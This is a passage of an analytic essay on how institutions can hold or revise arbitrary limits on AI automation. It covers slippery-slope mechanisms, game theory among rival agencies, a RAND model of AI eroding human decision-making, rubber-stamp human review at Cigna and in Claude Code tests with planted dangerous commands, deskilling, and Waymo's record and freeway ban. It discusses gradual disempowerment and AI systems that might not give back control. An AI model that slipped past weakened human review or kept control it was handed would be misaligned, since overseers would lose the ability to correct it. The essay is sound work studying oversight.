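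Tenenbaum and Raffman also mention a technical worry about Bratman's inference. When the self-torturer passes 25, this may be evidence that he will pass 26 and 27, but it needn't cause him to. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their acts cause, whereas under evidential decision theory they can also consider what their acts indicate. Bratman's inference seems to need evidential decision theory, although he thinks people who reject that theory should accept the inference too. Tenenbaum and Raffman grant him the point.

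The worry matters less for an institution, because one step can change the conditions under which it considers the next. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh catalogues ways this happens. He defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later take one you oppose.

He first argues that slides are unlikely if voters are rational, have plenty of time and have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite option and likes others less the further they are from it. Suppose five directors favour limits of 20%, 25%, 31%, 35% and 60%. If the limit is 30%, three vote to raise it to 31%. Only two then vote for 32%, so the agency stops at 31%. This supports Tenenbaum and Raffman, but it doesn't cover directors with the self-torturer's preferences, who have no favourite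 level and always prefer the next one.

It also assumes that the directors and their options stay the same. Volokh's main example is the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. He thinks registration could make confiscation easier because police would know which houses to search, and it may also give them legal grounds for searching. Registration could also discourage gun ownership, leaving fewer voters to oppose confiscation, though he finds that less likely.

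The agency's sunk investment could work like the register. Suppose the AI system can't decide disability claims until the agency spends $10 million connecting it to medical records. A single step that saves $1 million a year would take ten years to repay that. But once the agency has built the connection for a small pilot, the next step needs no new connection and saves money immediately. Directors who then take that step aren't committing the sunk-cost fallacy, because the step has become cheaper.

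Losing staff can change the votes. Volokh notes in *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* that a change in who may vote can lead to further changes. Suppose the officers elect the director who favours 25%, but lose that right when too few of them remain. The finance ministry then fills the seat with someone who favours 60%. The middle director now favours 35%, so the agency moves from 31% to 35% though no one has changed their mind. Rebuilding the staff may also become harder to fund because it would compete with the AI systems for money, as Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*.

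Precedent matters most where people can demand equal treatment. If AI decides housing claims in a day while disability claimants wait six weeks for an officer, the disability claimants will want to know why. Volokh points out that a court may rule that an institution can't lawfully do one thing without the other. A 30% limit is vulnerable to such a ruling because it leaves open which claims should make up the 30%.

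Finally, a middle position can become too difficult or expensive to maintain. Volokh notes in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test hard to apply. Suppose the agency's training college costs $7 million a year however many officers it trains. At 30% automation, officers decide 700,000 claims a year, and the college costs $10 per claim. At 90%, they decide 100,000, and it costs $70 per claim. Keeping the remaining officers therefore looks more wasteful as the agency approaches full automation.

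So Bratman's prediction is more plausible for institutions than for rational individuals, but only for some ways of crossing a limit. Going from 30% to 31% with the same software and nearly the same staff changes little. A pilot that needs a new data system, a new legal power or a new contract could change a great deal, even if it covers fewer claims.

### Limits that moved

Volokh's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes Sandra Starr, vice chairwoman of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, who in 1993 denied that there was a "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission's main concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. But attitudes to smoking were changing across the country, so the ban might have come anyway.

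Aviation offers a case closer to AI. US rules once required airliners above 80,000 pounds to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration replaced this arbitrary weight limit with a standard based on the crew's workload. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly a new generation of jets, in which automation did much of the engineer's work. The engineers' jobs then largely disappeared, but large airliners still carry two pilots more than forty years later. If this was a slide, it stopped where removing another pilot would have left nobody to take over from one who fell ill.

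Utah has also relaxed a limit, first allowing an AI system to renew prescriptions and then allowing another company's system to issue new ones. It is hard to tell whether the first permission helped bring about the second, because the state might have approved each on its merits.

Fear of a slippery slope can do harm even if no slide happens. Volokh describes people who would accept a modest measure but oppose it because they expect it to lead to one they hate. He suggests that firm limits can help. Gun owners who trust that the constitution protects their right to own guns can more easily accept a small restriction. Similarly, officers who would accept 30% automation may fight the first 5% unless they believe the limit will hold. A finance ministry that wants savings soon might therefore do better with a limit it can't easily change.

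### Rivals who can hold or cross a line

Trust also matters between institutions. Suppose two neighbouring benefits agencies share the training college, and each can keep to a 30% limit or cross it. If both keep to the limit, they keep the college going and do best. If only one does, it must pay for the whole college. The table lists the first agency's payoff, then the second's, and higher numbers are better.

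| | Second agency holds | Second agency crosses |
|---|---|---|
| First agency holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First agency crosses | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the second agency holds, the first gets 4 by holding and 3 by crossing, so it should hold. If the second crosses, the first gets 0 by holding and 2 by crossing, so it should cross. The outcome is therefore stable when both hold or both cross. Once each agency trusts the other to hold, neither gains by crossing, so the line needs no enforcement.

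The trust has to be fairly strong. If p is the chance that the other agency will hold, holding is worth 4p on average and crossing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding is better only if p is above two-thirds. This is harder to meet as the group grows. Suppose five agencies share the college and a single crossing ruins the arrangement. If each of the other four is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just below the two-thirds required.

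Two companies competing for the same customers may face a harsher game, in which a company that crosses the limit alone cuts its costs and takes the other's business.

| | Second company holds | Second company crosses |
|---|---|---|
| First company holds | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First company crosses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each company does better by crossing whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other holds and 1 instead of 0 if it crosses. Both therefore cross and get 1, although both would prefer to hold and get 3. Trust doesn't help, since a company certain that its rival would hold would still gain 2 by crossing. A company that bound itself unilaterally would get 0, the worst outcome, because its rival would cross.

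A penalty for crossing can fix this if it is larger than 2. With a penalty of 2.5, a company that crosses alone gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding. A penalty of 1.5 would stop the companies from both crossing, but each would still want to be the only one that did. The penalty has to be larger if inspectors might miss a crossing. If they catch half of all crossings, it must be above 4.

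Repeated dealings can replace a penalty. Suppose that if either company crosses, both cross in every later round. If there is always an even chance of another round, a company that keeps holding can expect 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. A company that crosses gets 5 now and can expect 1 more from later rounds, which also adds up to 6. Holding is the better choice only if another round is more likely than not. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the crossing, the chance of another round must be above about 71%. And if crossing would let one company drive the other out of business, there might be no later rounds in which to retaliate.

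Somebody must also be willing to impose the penalty. A government that has threatened to fine its leading AI company may prefer to forgive it once it has crossed the limit, especially if foreign rivals are close behind. A company that expects this will ignore the threat. Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame perfect if each player would still want to follow theirs at every later point, including points that would never arise if everyone followed their strategies. Tenenbaum and Raffman suspect that rational strategies don't always have to pass this test, but they don't pursue the question, and a regulator would be unwise to count on their being right.

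Governments have no regulator above them, so they try to make treaties, but a single state was able to block negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva. They might reach agreement more easily where the payoffs resemble those of the first game. In either game, moving the line from 30% to 31% would hardly change the payoffs, so it isn't a weakness that the line's exact position is arbitrary. But the rivals need to have the same line in mind, which is easier if the line is conspicuous. If one company promises 30% and the other promises "meaningful human control", neither can be sure when the other has crossed the line.

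### Who could still decide

All of this assumes that people can tell how much control they have given up. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the research organisation RAND, try to measure this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They treat the loss of control as a change in which groups can settle a decision, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a choice. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

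Suppose the agency has a board of five directors that decides by majority. Any three directors can settle a vote, and there are ten such groups of three. If the agency gives two seats to AI systems, only one of those groups consists entirely of people. If AI systems take a third seat, no group consists entirely of people and one consists entirely of AI systems. There would therefore be a reason to set the limit at exactly two.

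Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe how people can lose influence when they drop out of decisions, when AI systems join the deciding group, or when AI chooses which options the group sees. The last is hardest to spot. Five human directors may still cast every vote on a budget even though an AI system cut fifty possible budgets to three before the meeting. An auditor would have to examine how the system chose those three.

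In their model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human board that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, the whole board, so the number of coalitions means little unless we know who is in them. An end state in the model also doesn't show that any institution is heading towards it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to return from it: the AI systems would have to agree to give back control, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. Evidence could count for or against each of these claims.

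The model fits a board better than it fits the agency's claims. Either an officer or the AI system decides each claim, so the share that people decide falls by one percentage point at a time, and no single step matters as the third seat does on the board. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions, but the agency would still have to decide how much. As in other accounts of gradual disempowerment, no single change need look catastrophic, so they advise organisations to follow the trend. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to estimate how a new model might affect human decision-making.

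Their most useful advice for the agency is probably to test whether it could return decisions to humans. Suppose an officer takes three years to train and each experienced officer can train one recruit at a time. The number of officers can then double every three years. At 30% automation, the agency still has 70% of its original officers and could return to full strength in three years. It would need six years at 60% and twelve at 90%, and at 100% it would have nobody to train recruits.

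On these figures, 50% is the highest level from which the agency could recover within three years. A board that insists on being able to recover that quickly has a reason to set its limit no higher than 50%, whatever its rivals do and whoever sits on the board. It could still choose 30% because of the harm to claimants, but 50% would no longer be arbitrary, because it would depend on how quickly officers can train recruits, which the agency could find out by trying.

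## Whether a required human reviewer still decides

The benefits agency can count how many officers it employs, but it may not notice when they stop deciding claims. Suppose it replaces its 30% limit with a human-in-the-loop requirement: an officer must sign each decision the AI system drafts before the decision takes effect. If the officers sign every draft without checking it, the agency complies with the rule even though the AI system decides every claim.

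A rule that requires human review may stay in force without protecting what the agency wrote it to protect. The case for keeping an arbitrary line assumed that a line protects its purpose as long as it holds. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggested that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies also make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because everyone assumes that somebody will catch the mistakes.

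### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how the US health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. A program called PxDx flagged claims for tests and treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Many states expect a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the refusals, but former employees said the doctors did so in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

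Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors put together.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because reviews took place after treatment. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law, and denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". PxDx was much simpler than a modern AI system, but a doctor who doesn't open the file can't catch mistakes made by either.

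The list also grew by steps. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. Officials estimated that the change would lead Cigna to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year, save it roughly $2.4 million, and make some customers unhappy. Cigna added the test. At 1.2 seconds each, the extra signatures would take about six hours a year, so requiring them did almost nothing to slow the list's growth.

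Patients sued in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the allegations and let the rest of the case go ahead. Courthouse News reported that he rejected a reading of the insurance plan under which it would be enough that a medical director "pushes the button". He ruled only on whether the allegations could support a case.

The court could examine whether the person who signed actually made the decision, but the process is slow. In August 2026 the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a timetable under which they would still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the patients can sue as a group. Meanwhile, Cigna announced a $3 billion productivity drive that includes AI (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*).

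### Why reviewers approve

Cigna's doctors had almost no time per case, but people also defer to machines when nobody is rushing them. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it.

Claude Code is a tool in which Anthropic's model Claude writes and runs software. In its manual mode, Claude asks the user's permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little about whether users review them. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

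Anthropic makes the automatic check, so it has an interest in this comparison. The testers were working in a practice environment, and people guarding their own files might take more care. Still, the testers seem to have got used to approving requests. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and low stakes don't easily explain that drop.

Users also hand over more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Notes on the study at jc-aiwiki put the share above 40% for users with 750 or more sessions. The notes also say that experienced users interrupt Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users may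 have stopped checking each action and started watching for problems. That can work for software, where a user can often undo a mistake, but it would work less well when a mistake has already made a claimant miss the rent.

Deference also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants had only to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those with the extra work corrected fewer mistakes. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. This matters for the agency because an officer can just sign a draft refusal, but will usually have to write a new decision to disagree with it.

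An officer who sees only the AI system's summary has nothing to check it against. Adding an explanation may not help, since *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. But according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. A draft that linked to the payslip it relied on would therefore probably help an officer more than a fluent paragraph of reasons.

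The officer may also have little to gain from disagreeing. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that, for oversight to be real, staff whose employer measures their speed must be able to overrule the system without harming their careers. Green adds that oversight rules can shift blame onto front-line staff. An officer with a daily target would take the blame for a wrong signature even though she chose neither the software nor the target.

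Review can fail even when the facts are simple. New York's transit authority used AI-enabled cameras on buses to catch drivers blocking bus lanes. In 2024, about 3,800 vehicles got tickets by mistake, including more than 870 that were legally parked. The authority said its staff reviewed the cases, according to Rutgers University's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions*.

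### Reviewers who do catch mistakes

Many of the worst results on automation bias come from people doing unfamiliar tasks with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on work like their own, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. An experienced benefits officer is more like these experts than like an online worker.

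Field evidence points the same way in at least one case. Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. They had their own information from the callers who reported concerns and from the families' records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice, so deference doesn't always grow with time.

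Claude Code users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. A plan gives them something to judge, whereas the fiftieth request to run a command mostly interrupts them. The agency might get more from its officers by asking them to review fewer, more substantial decisions.

One Cigna case shows that the outcome of a review can depend on who does it and what they can see. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Then an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

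Reviewers can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The West Point sample followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public, but both groups rejected right advice about 45% of the time. Fuqua (2026) reports in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* that, in a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals, reviewers often used their judgement to edit strong AI output back towards average quality.

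In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. So the experts usually kept their first answer. The changes were for the worse slightly more often than for the better, but a more accurate AI system could easily reverse that.

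Together, these studies suggest that review works best when experts do their own work with their own information, which is also the kind of review that saves the agency the least. They don't support Green's pessimism about every kind of reviewer.

### Whether the skill survives

Officers who spend years checking drafts may lose the ability to decide claims themselves. If so, the agency couldn't take decisions back from the AI as fast as it estimated. If a third of the remaining officers at 30% automation could no longer decide a claim unaided, only about 47% of the original number could train recruits, and the agency would be just short of full strength after three years.

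The evidence of lost skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill, and notes that a change in the patients or the season might explain the drop.

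A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

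| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI. Some of that gain seems to remain in the last column, but it disappears once the researchers adjust for differences between patients and doctors. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so a modest loss of skill is compatible with both studies.

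The colonoscopy evidence may also understate the risk to officers, because the doctors still steered the instrument and looked at the screen themselves while the AI was on. An officer who signs finished drafts practises much less of her job, and probably for years rather than months. Officers won't necessarily lose their skill, but it would be reckless for the agency not to check.

### What a signature can prove

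The agency can write a bright-line rule, such as "an officer signs every refusal", or a standard, such as "an officer really decides every refusal". An officer can follow the bright-line rule by signing a refusal without deciding it. The standard rightly requires a real decision, but it is vague because no exact number of minutes makes a review real.

So the self-torturer's series can begin again while everyone follows the rule. Suppose an officer works seven hours a day and reviews 40 drafts, which gives her ten and a half minutes for each. The finance ministry's official asks for 41. That leaves her about 15 seconds less per draft, and nobody could show that 15 seconds matter. He can ask for 42 next month, and he can keep raising the number without ever proposing that AI should decide anything. At 420 drafts a day she has a minute for each, and at Cigna's pace she would get through 21,000.

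Written guidance can make it easier for a reviewer to approve AI output without checking it. The State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation* lets many uses of AI meet the human review requirement through existing approvals, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket. In its low-risk example, a reviewer must also verify names, amounts and conclusions. That seems proportionate for an internal memo, but a record of closed tickets wouldn't show whether anyone had done these checks.

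The signature has some value. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that Cigna's plan terms required a medical director to review claims of this kind, which gave the patients a promise they could sue over. But the agency could mistake a full set of signatures for proof that it can safely automate more.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one, produce evidence that its reviewers can do what the policy requires of them, and submit the justification and evidence for public approval. This would stop an agency from relying on review it has never tested, but it leaves open how the agency would know five years later whether the review still worked.

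### Repairs an auditor can check

A minimum review time would at least limit how many decisions each reviewer could sign. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of those 300,000 refusals, the work would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100, enough to occupy nearly 80 doctors full time for the two months. Five minutes is as arbitrary as 30%, and the agency would have the same reasons for keeping to it.

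But an officer can leave a file open without reading it. In the pathology study, experts switched to a wrong answer at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, although time pressure made their errors larger. More time may therefore limit the harm from deferring to the AI without stopping reviewers from deferring.

Overrule rates are easy to report, but they don't show whether officers are overruling the right drafts. If 200 of 10,000 drafts are wrong, an officer who overrules exactly those 200 has the same 2% rate as one who overrules 200 at random and catches about four of the errors. If the ministry set a minimum rate, officers could meet it by changing drafts that were fine. A sudden fall in the rate is still worth investigating, especially if claimants are winning as many appeals as before.

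Planted test cases measure something closer to what the agency cares about. The agency could slip drafts with known errors into the officers' ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many they catch. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* adds that a test must also measure whether people leave correct output alone, since otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The agency should plant cases late in the day as well as early, because the testers refused much less often later in a session.

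The results would give a more precise estimate for the whole agency than for any one officer. If officers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is between about 71% and 87%. If one officer catches eight out of ten, her true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, a range too wide to justify disciplining her. Somebody also has to think of an error before planting it, so planted cases can't test whether officers would notice a kind of mistake the system has never made before.

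For that, the agency could have officers decide a random share of claims without AI, then compare their decisions with the drafts they hadn't seen. On the agency's figures, setting aside 5% of its million claims would cost about $5 million a year in lost savings. If the system began to misread a group that makes up one claim in 1,000, the sample would contain about 50 of that group's claims, probably enough to reveal a pattern. Asking officers to record their own answer before they see the draft would also allow this comparison, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that this order reduces over-reliance. An auditor could confirm the order from the time stamps.

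Unaided work should also help officers keep their skill. After the Polish study, experts quoted by The Decoder called for regular practice without AI. But the Polish doctors were still doing some colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, so a small share of unaided work may not be enough. The agency would have to watch how its officers perform on unaided claims and raise the share if their performance drops.

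The agency could also use the test results to decide which claims count towards its limit. If officers sign 70% of claims but catch only 14% of planted errors, as the testers did, the agency should count those claims as automated, which would put it far past 30%. The pass mark would also be arbitrary, but the official could no longer get round the limit by asking for one more draft a day. Once the officers were too rushed to catch the planted errors, the extra drafts would count towards the limit.

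## When a fixed limit should be moved

The benefits agency's 30% limit might be wrong even if its officers catch every planted error and its directors keep to the limit. The directors set it for one AI system, which the supplier has probably since replaced with a better one. Keeping an outdated limit wastes money and, in some fields, causes deaths.

The agency's invented figures show how the cost grows. Automating s% of claims saved s million dollars a year and did s²/60 million dollars of harm, so the best level was 30%. Suppose a better system now reduces the harm by the same proportion at every level.

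| Fall in harm | New best level | Yearly cost of staying at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.5% | $0.75 million |
| 25% | 40% | $1.25 million |
| 50% | 60% | $7.5 million |
| 70% | 100% | $24.5 million |

The agency loses little by ignoring a modest improvement in the system, but a great deal by ignoring a large one. However, a better system reduces only the harm from wrong decisions. The estimate also included lost skill, and officers leave just as fast when the system is good. If wrong decisions cause half the harm, a system that makes half as many of them reduces the total by only 25%. The best level is then 40%, not 60%.

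### Fewer crashes and a freeway ban

The injuries that could result from keeping a fixed limit are easiest to count for driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, analysed the 271 million miles its cars had driven without a driver by June 2026. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), it reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Waymo estimated the human total by applying a crash rate for human drivers to the same distance. The two figures imply about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo.

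Waymo has an interest in a favorable result because it needs regulators' permission to expand. The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo uses for comparison, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, advises caution about the method. Still, if human drivers had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo assumed, its cars would have had about 64% fewer than they did. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The average may hide places where Waymo does worse, though, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles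 out Austin.

If a regulator had capped driverless driving at half of Waymo's actual distance and people had driven the rest, there would have been about 420 more injury crashes, based on Waymo's figures. That the limit had to be set somewhere would be a poor justification to give the people in those crashes.

In the same autumn, however, California imposed a new limit on Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the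 department had already tried corrective actions and restrictions, but the cars had kept entering construction zones. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. The ban covers only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was the second such halt of the year.

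The safety record is compatible with the ban because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be bad at construction zones, which make up a tiny part of its mileage. The department would learn almost nothing about them from another 100 million miles on city streets. To be 95% confident that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one construction zone in 10,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 30,000 without wrongly entering any.

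California's limit is also narrow. It covers one kind of road rather than a share of all driving, so it gives up few of the benefits that Waymo reports. But MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) notes that the ban applies to driverless testing as well as paid rides, so Waymo will have to gather much of its evidence in other ways, such as on closed courses or with a person at the wheel. If a limit forbade every kind of trial, no one could find out whether it was out of date.

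### What a plan could have foreseen

An institution that wants to move a limit because AI has improved needs to know whether the improvement releases it from the plan that set the limit. Under Quinn's principle, a reasonable plan still binds if the planner correctly foresaw the later facts. Any institution that adopted AI in recent years could foresee that the systems would improve, so on a simple reading it is still bound by its plan.

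Oddly, that reading would let a careless board that never thought about better systems raise its limit when one arrived, but would keep a careful board that predicted the new system exactly at 30%. Quinn's word "reasonable" resolves this. A board that expects errors to halve within five years but sets a limit that ignores errors hasn't made a very reasonable plan. It should have planned to stop at 30% until errors halved and then reconsider the limit.

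White's rule leads to the same conclusion more directly. It forbids a step only if no reasonable plan would have included it. If a sensible board could have planned at the start to go to 40% once errors halved, the agency may do so when they halve, even if nobody wrote that plan down. The rule lapses if relevant circumstances change in ways the agency couldn't have foreseen, such as the arrival of a new kind of system that makes different mistakes, and the directors would then have to plan again. Few boards could now claim that better software in general was unforeseeable.

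Bratman's test is whether the agency would later regret abandoning the limit. Budolfson thinks this may give Bratman an advantage over stricter defenders of plans. A self-torturer who finds the pain easier to live with than he expected can raise his stopping point, since he has no reason to expect regret. The test is harder for the agency to apply, because its directors would have to guess how they will feel in the year the supplier withdraws, and they can't infer much about that from last year's low error rate.

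### Revising a resolution and giving in

*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), by the philosopher Richard Holton, bears on the motives of the official and the directors, which these principles barely address. Holton defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat contrary desires that a person expects. Someone who resolves to work this evening because she knows she will be tempted not to, and then gives in, is weak-willed, whereas someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and then fancies another is at worst fickle.

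But not everyone who drops a resolution is weak-willed. Holton imagines resolving to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. After one day the thirst is far worse than expected, and carrying on would be stubborn. Holton defines weakness of will as *unreasonably* revising a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. He also thinks a person isn't weak-willed if she revises a resolution because she has come to believe it rested on a false premise. This holds even if her new belief is unreasonable, unless it is a rationalisation produced by those same desires.

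The agency's problem fits that exception rather well. The directors set a limit at 30% to withstand the wish to save money and the thought that one more step does no harm. Although "the model got better" sounds like a report that the limit's premise is now false, the directors could have predicted in their first year that somebody would say it at every budget meeting, because suppliers constantly release new versions and the ministry always wants to save money.

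Rationalisations are hard to catch. In the abstract of a 2004 paper, *Rational Resolve*, printed in his *Bibliography*, Holton accepts evidence that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and not always irrationally. For example, an official who hopes for savings may read the supplier's test results before the complaints file, and his conclusion may be reasonable given what he has read.

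So it is more useful to ask about the evidence than about the official's sincerity. If the directors would probably have heard this even if 30% were still the right limit, they learn very little from it. Suppose they think there is a one-in-five chance that 40% has become acceptable.

| What the directors learn | Chance of learning it if 40% is acceptable | Chance if it isn't | Their confidence in 40% afterwards |
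|---|---|---|---|
| Another step would save $1 million | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| The supplier announces a better model | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| Errors fall in the agency's own test, and officers show that they can take cases back | 80% | 10% | 67% |

The supplier's announcement may be entirely true, but it barely changes the directors' minds because they would probably have received one anyway. A measured result influences them more because it could easily have come out the other way.

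### Two requests for a higher limit

The finance ministry's official first asks for 31% because it would save another million dollars. The directors already knew that, so agreeing would be a clear case of what Holton calls weakness of will. White's rule would still let them agree, but only for a reason they could have used on any day since they set the limit.

He supports his second request with evidence. The agency has officers decide 50,000 claims a year without seeing the AI system's drafts, then compares their decisions with the drafts. Wrong refusals in the drafts have fallen from 300 to 150. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large, though the directors should check that the claims haven't become easier. For a month, officers in one region also decided every claim without the system and cleared them on time.

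The directors should take this request seriously, and the theories agree on the reason: the board may have expected better software, but it couldn't have known that errors would halve by this year or that the officers would keep their skill. If wrong decisions caused half the harm, the best level is now about 40%. That is still below 50%, the highest level from which the agency could recover within three years, and improving the model can't raise that maximum.

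The request would be much weaker without the month-long exercise. The limit protects both the accuracy of decisions and the agency's ability to correct them, and a fall in errors does not show whether officers could take over. Officers might even become less skilled as errors fall, since those who rarely see a mistake get less practice at finding one.

If the directors agree, they should move to the new level in one decision and record the evidence they used. Otherwise the official could use the same fall in errors to justify 31% this year, 32% next year, and eventually 45%. The directors should also compare the new level with 0%, as White advises, because treating 30% as the starting point could lead them to accept 60%.

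### When to reopen the question

The directors have to reconsider the limit before they can revise it, and Holton thinks the danger starts there. Fully reconsidering a resolution means suspending it, which he compares to unbolting a sluice just to feel the force of the water and then being unable to hold it back. Once a person is reconsidering, the earlier resolution is only one consideration among many. He therefore thinks a resolution's force lies mostly in giving a person a reason not to reconsider it when the desires it was meant to defeat prompt them to.

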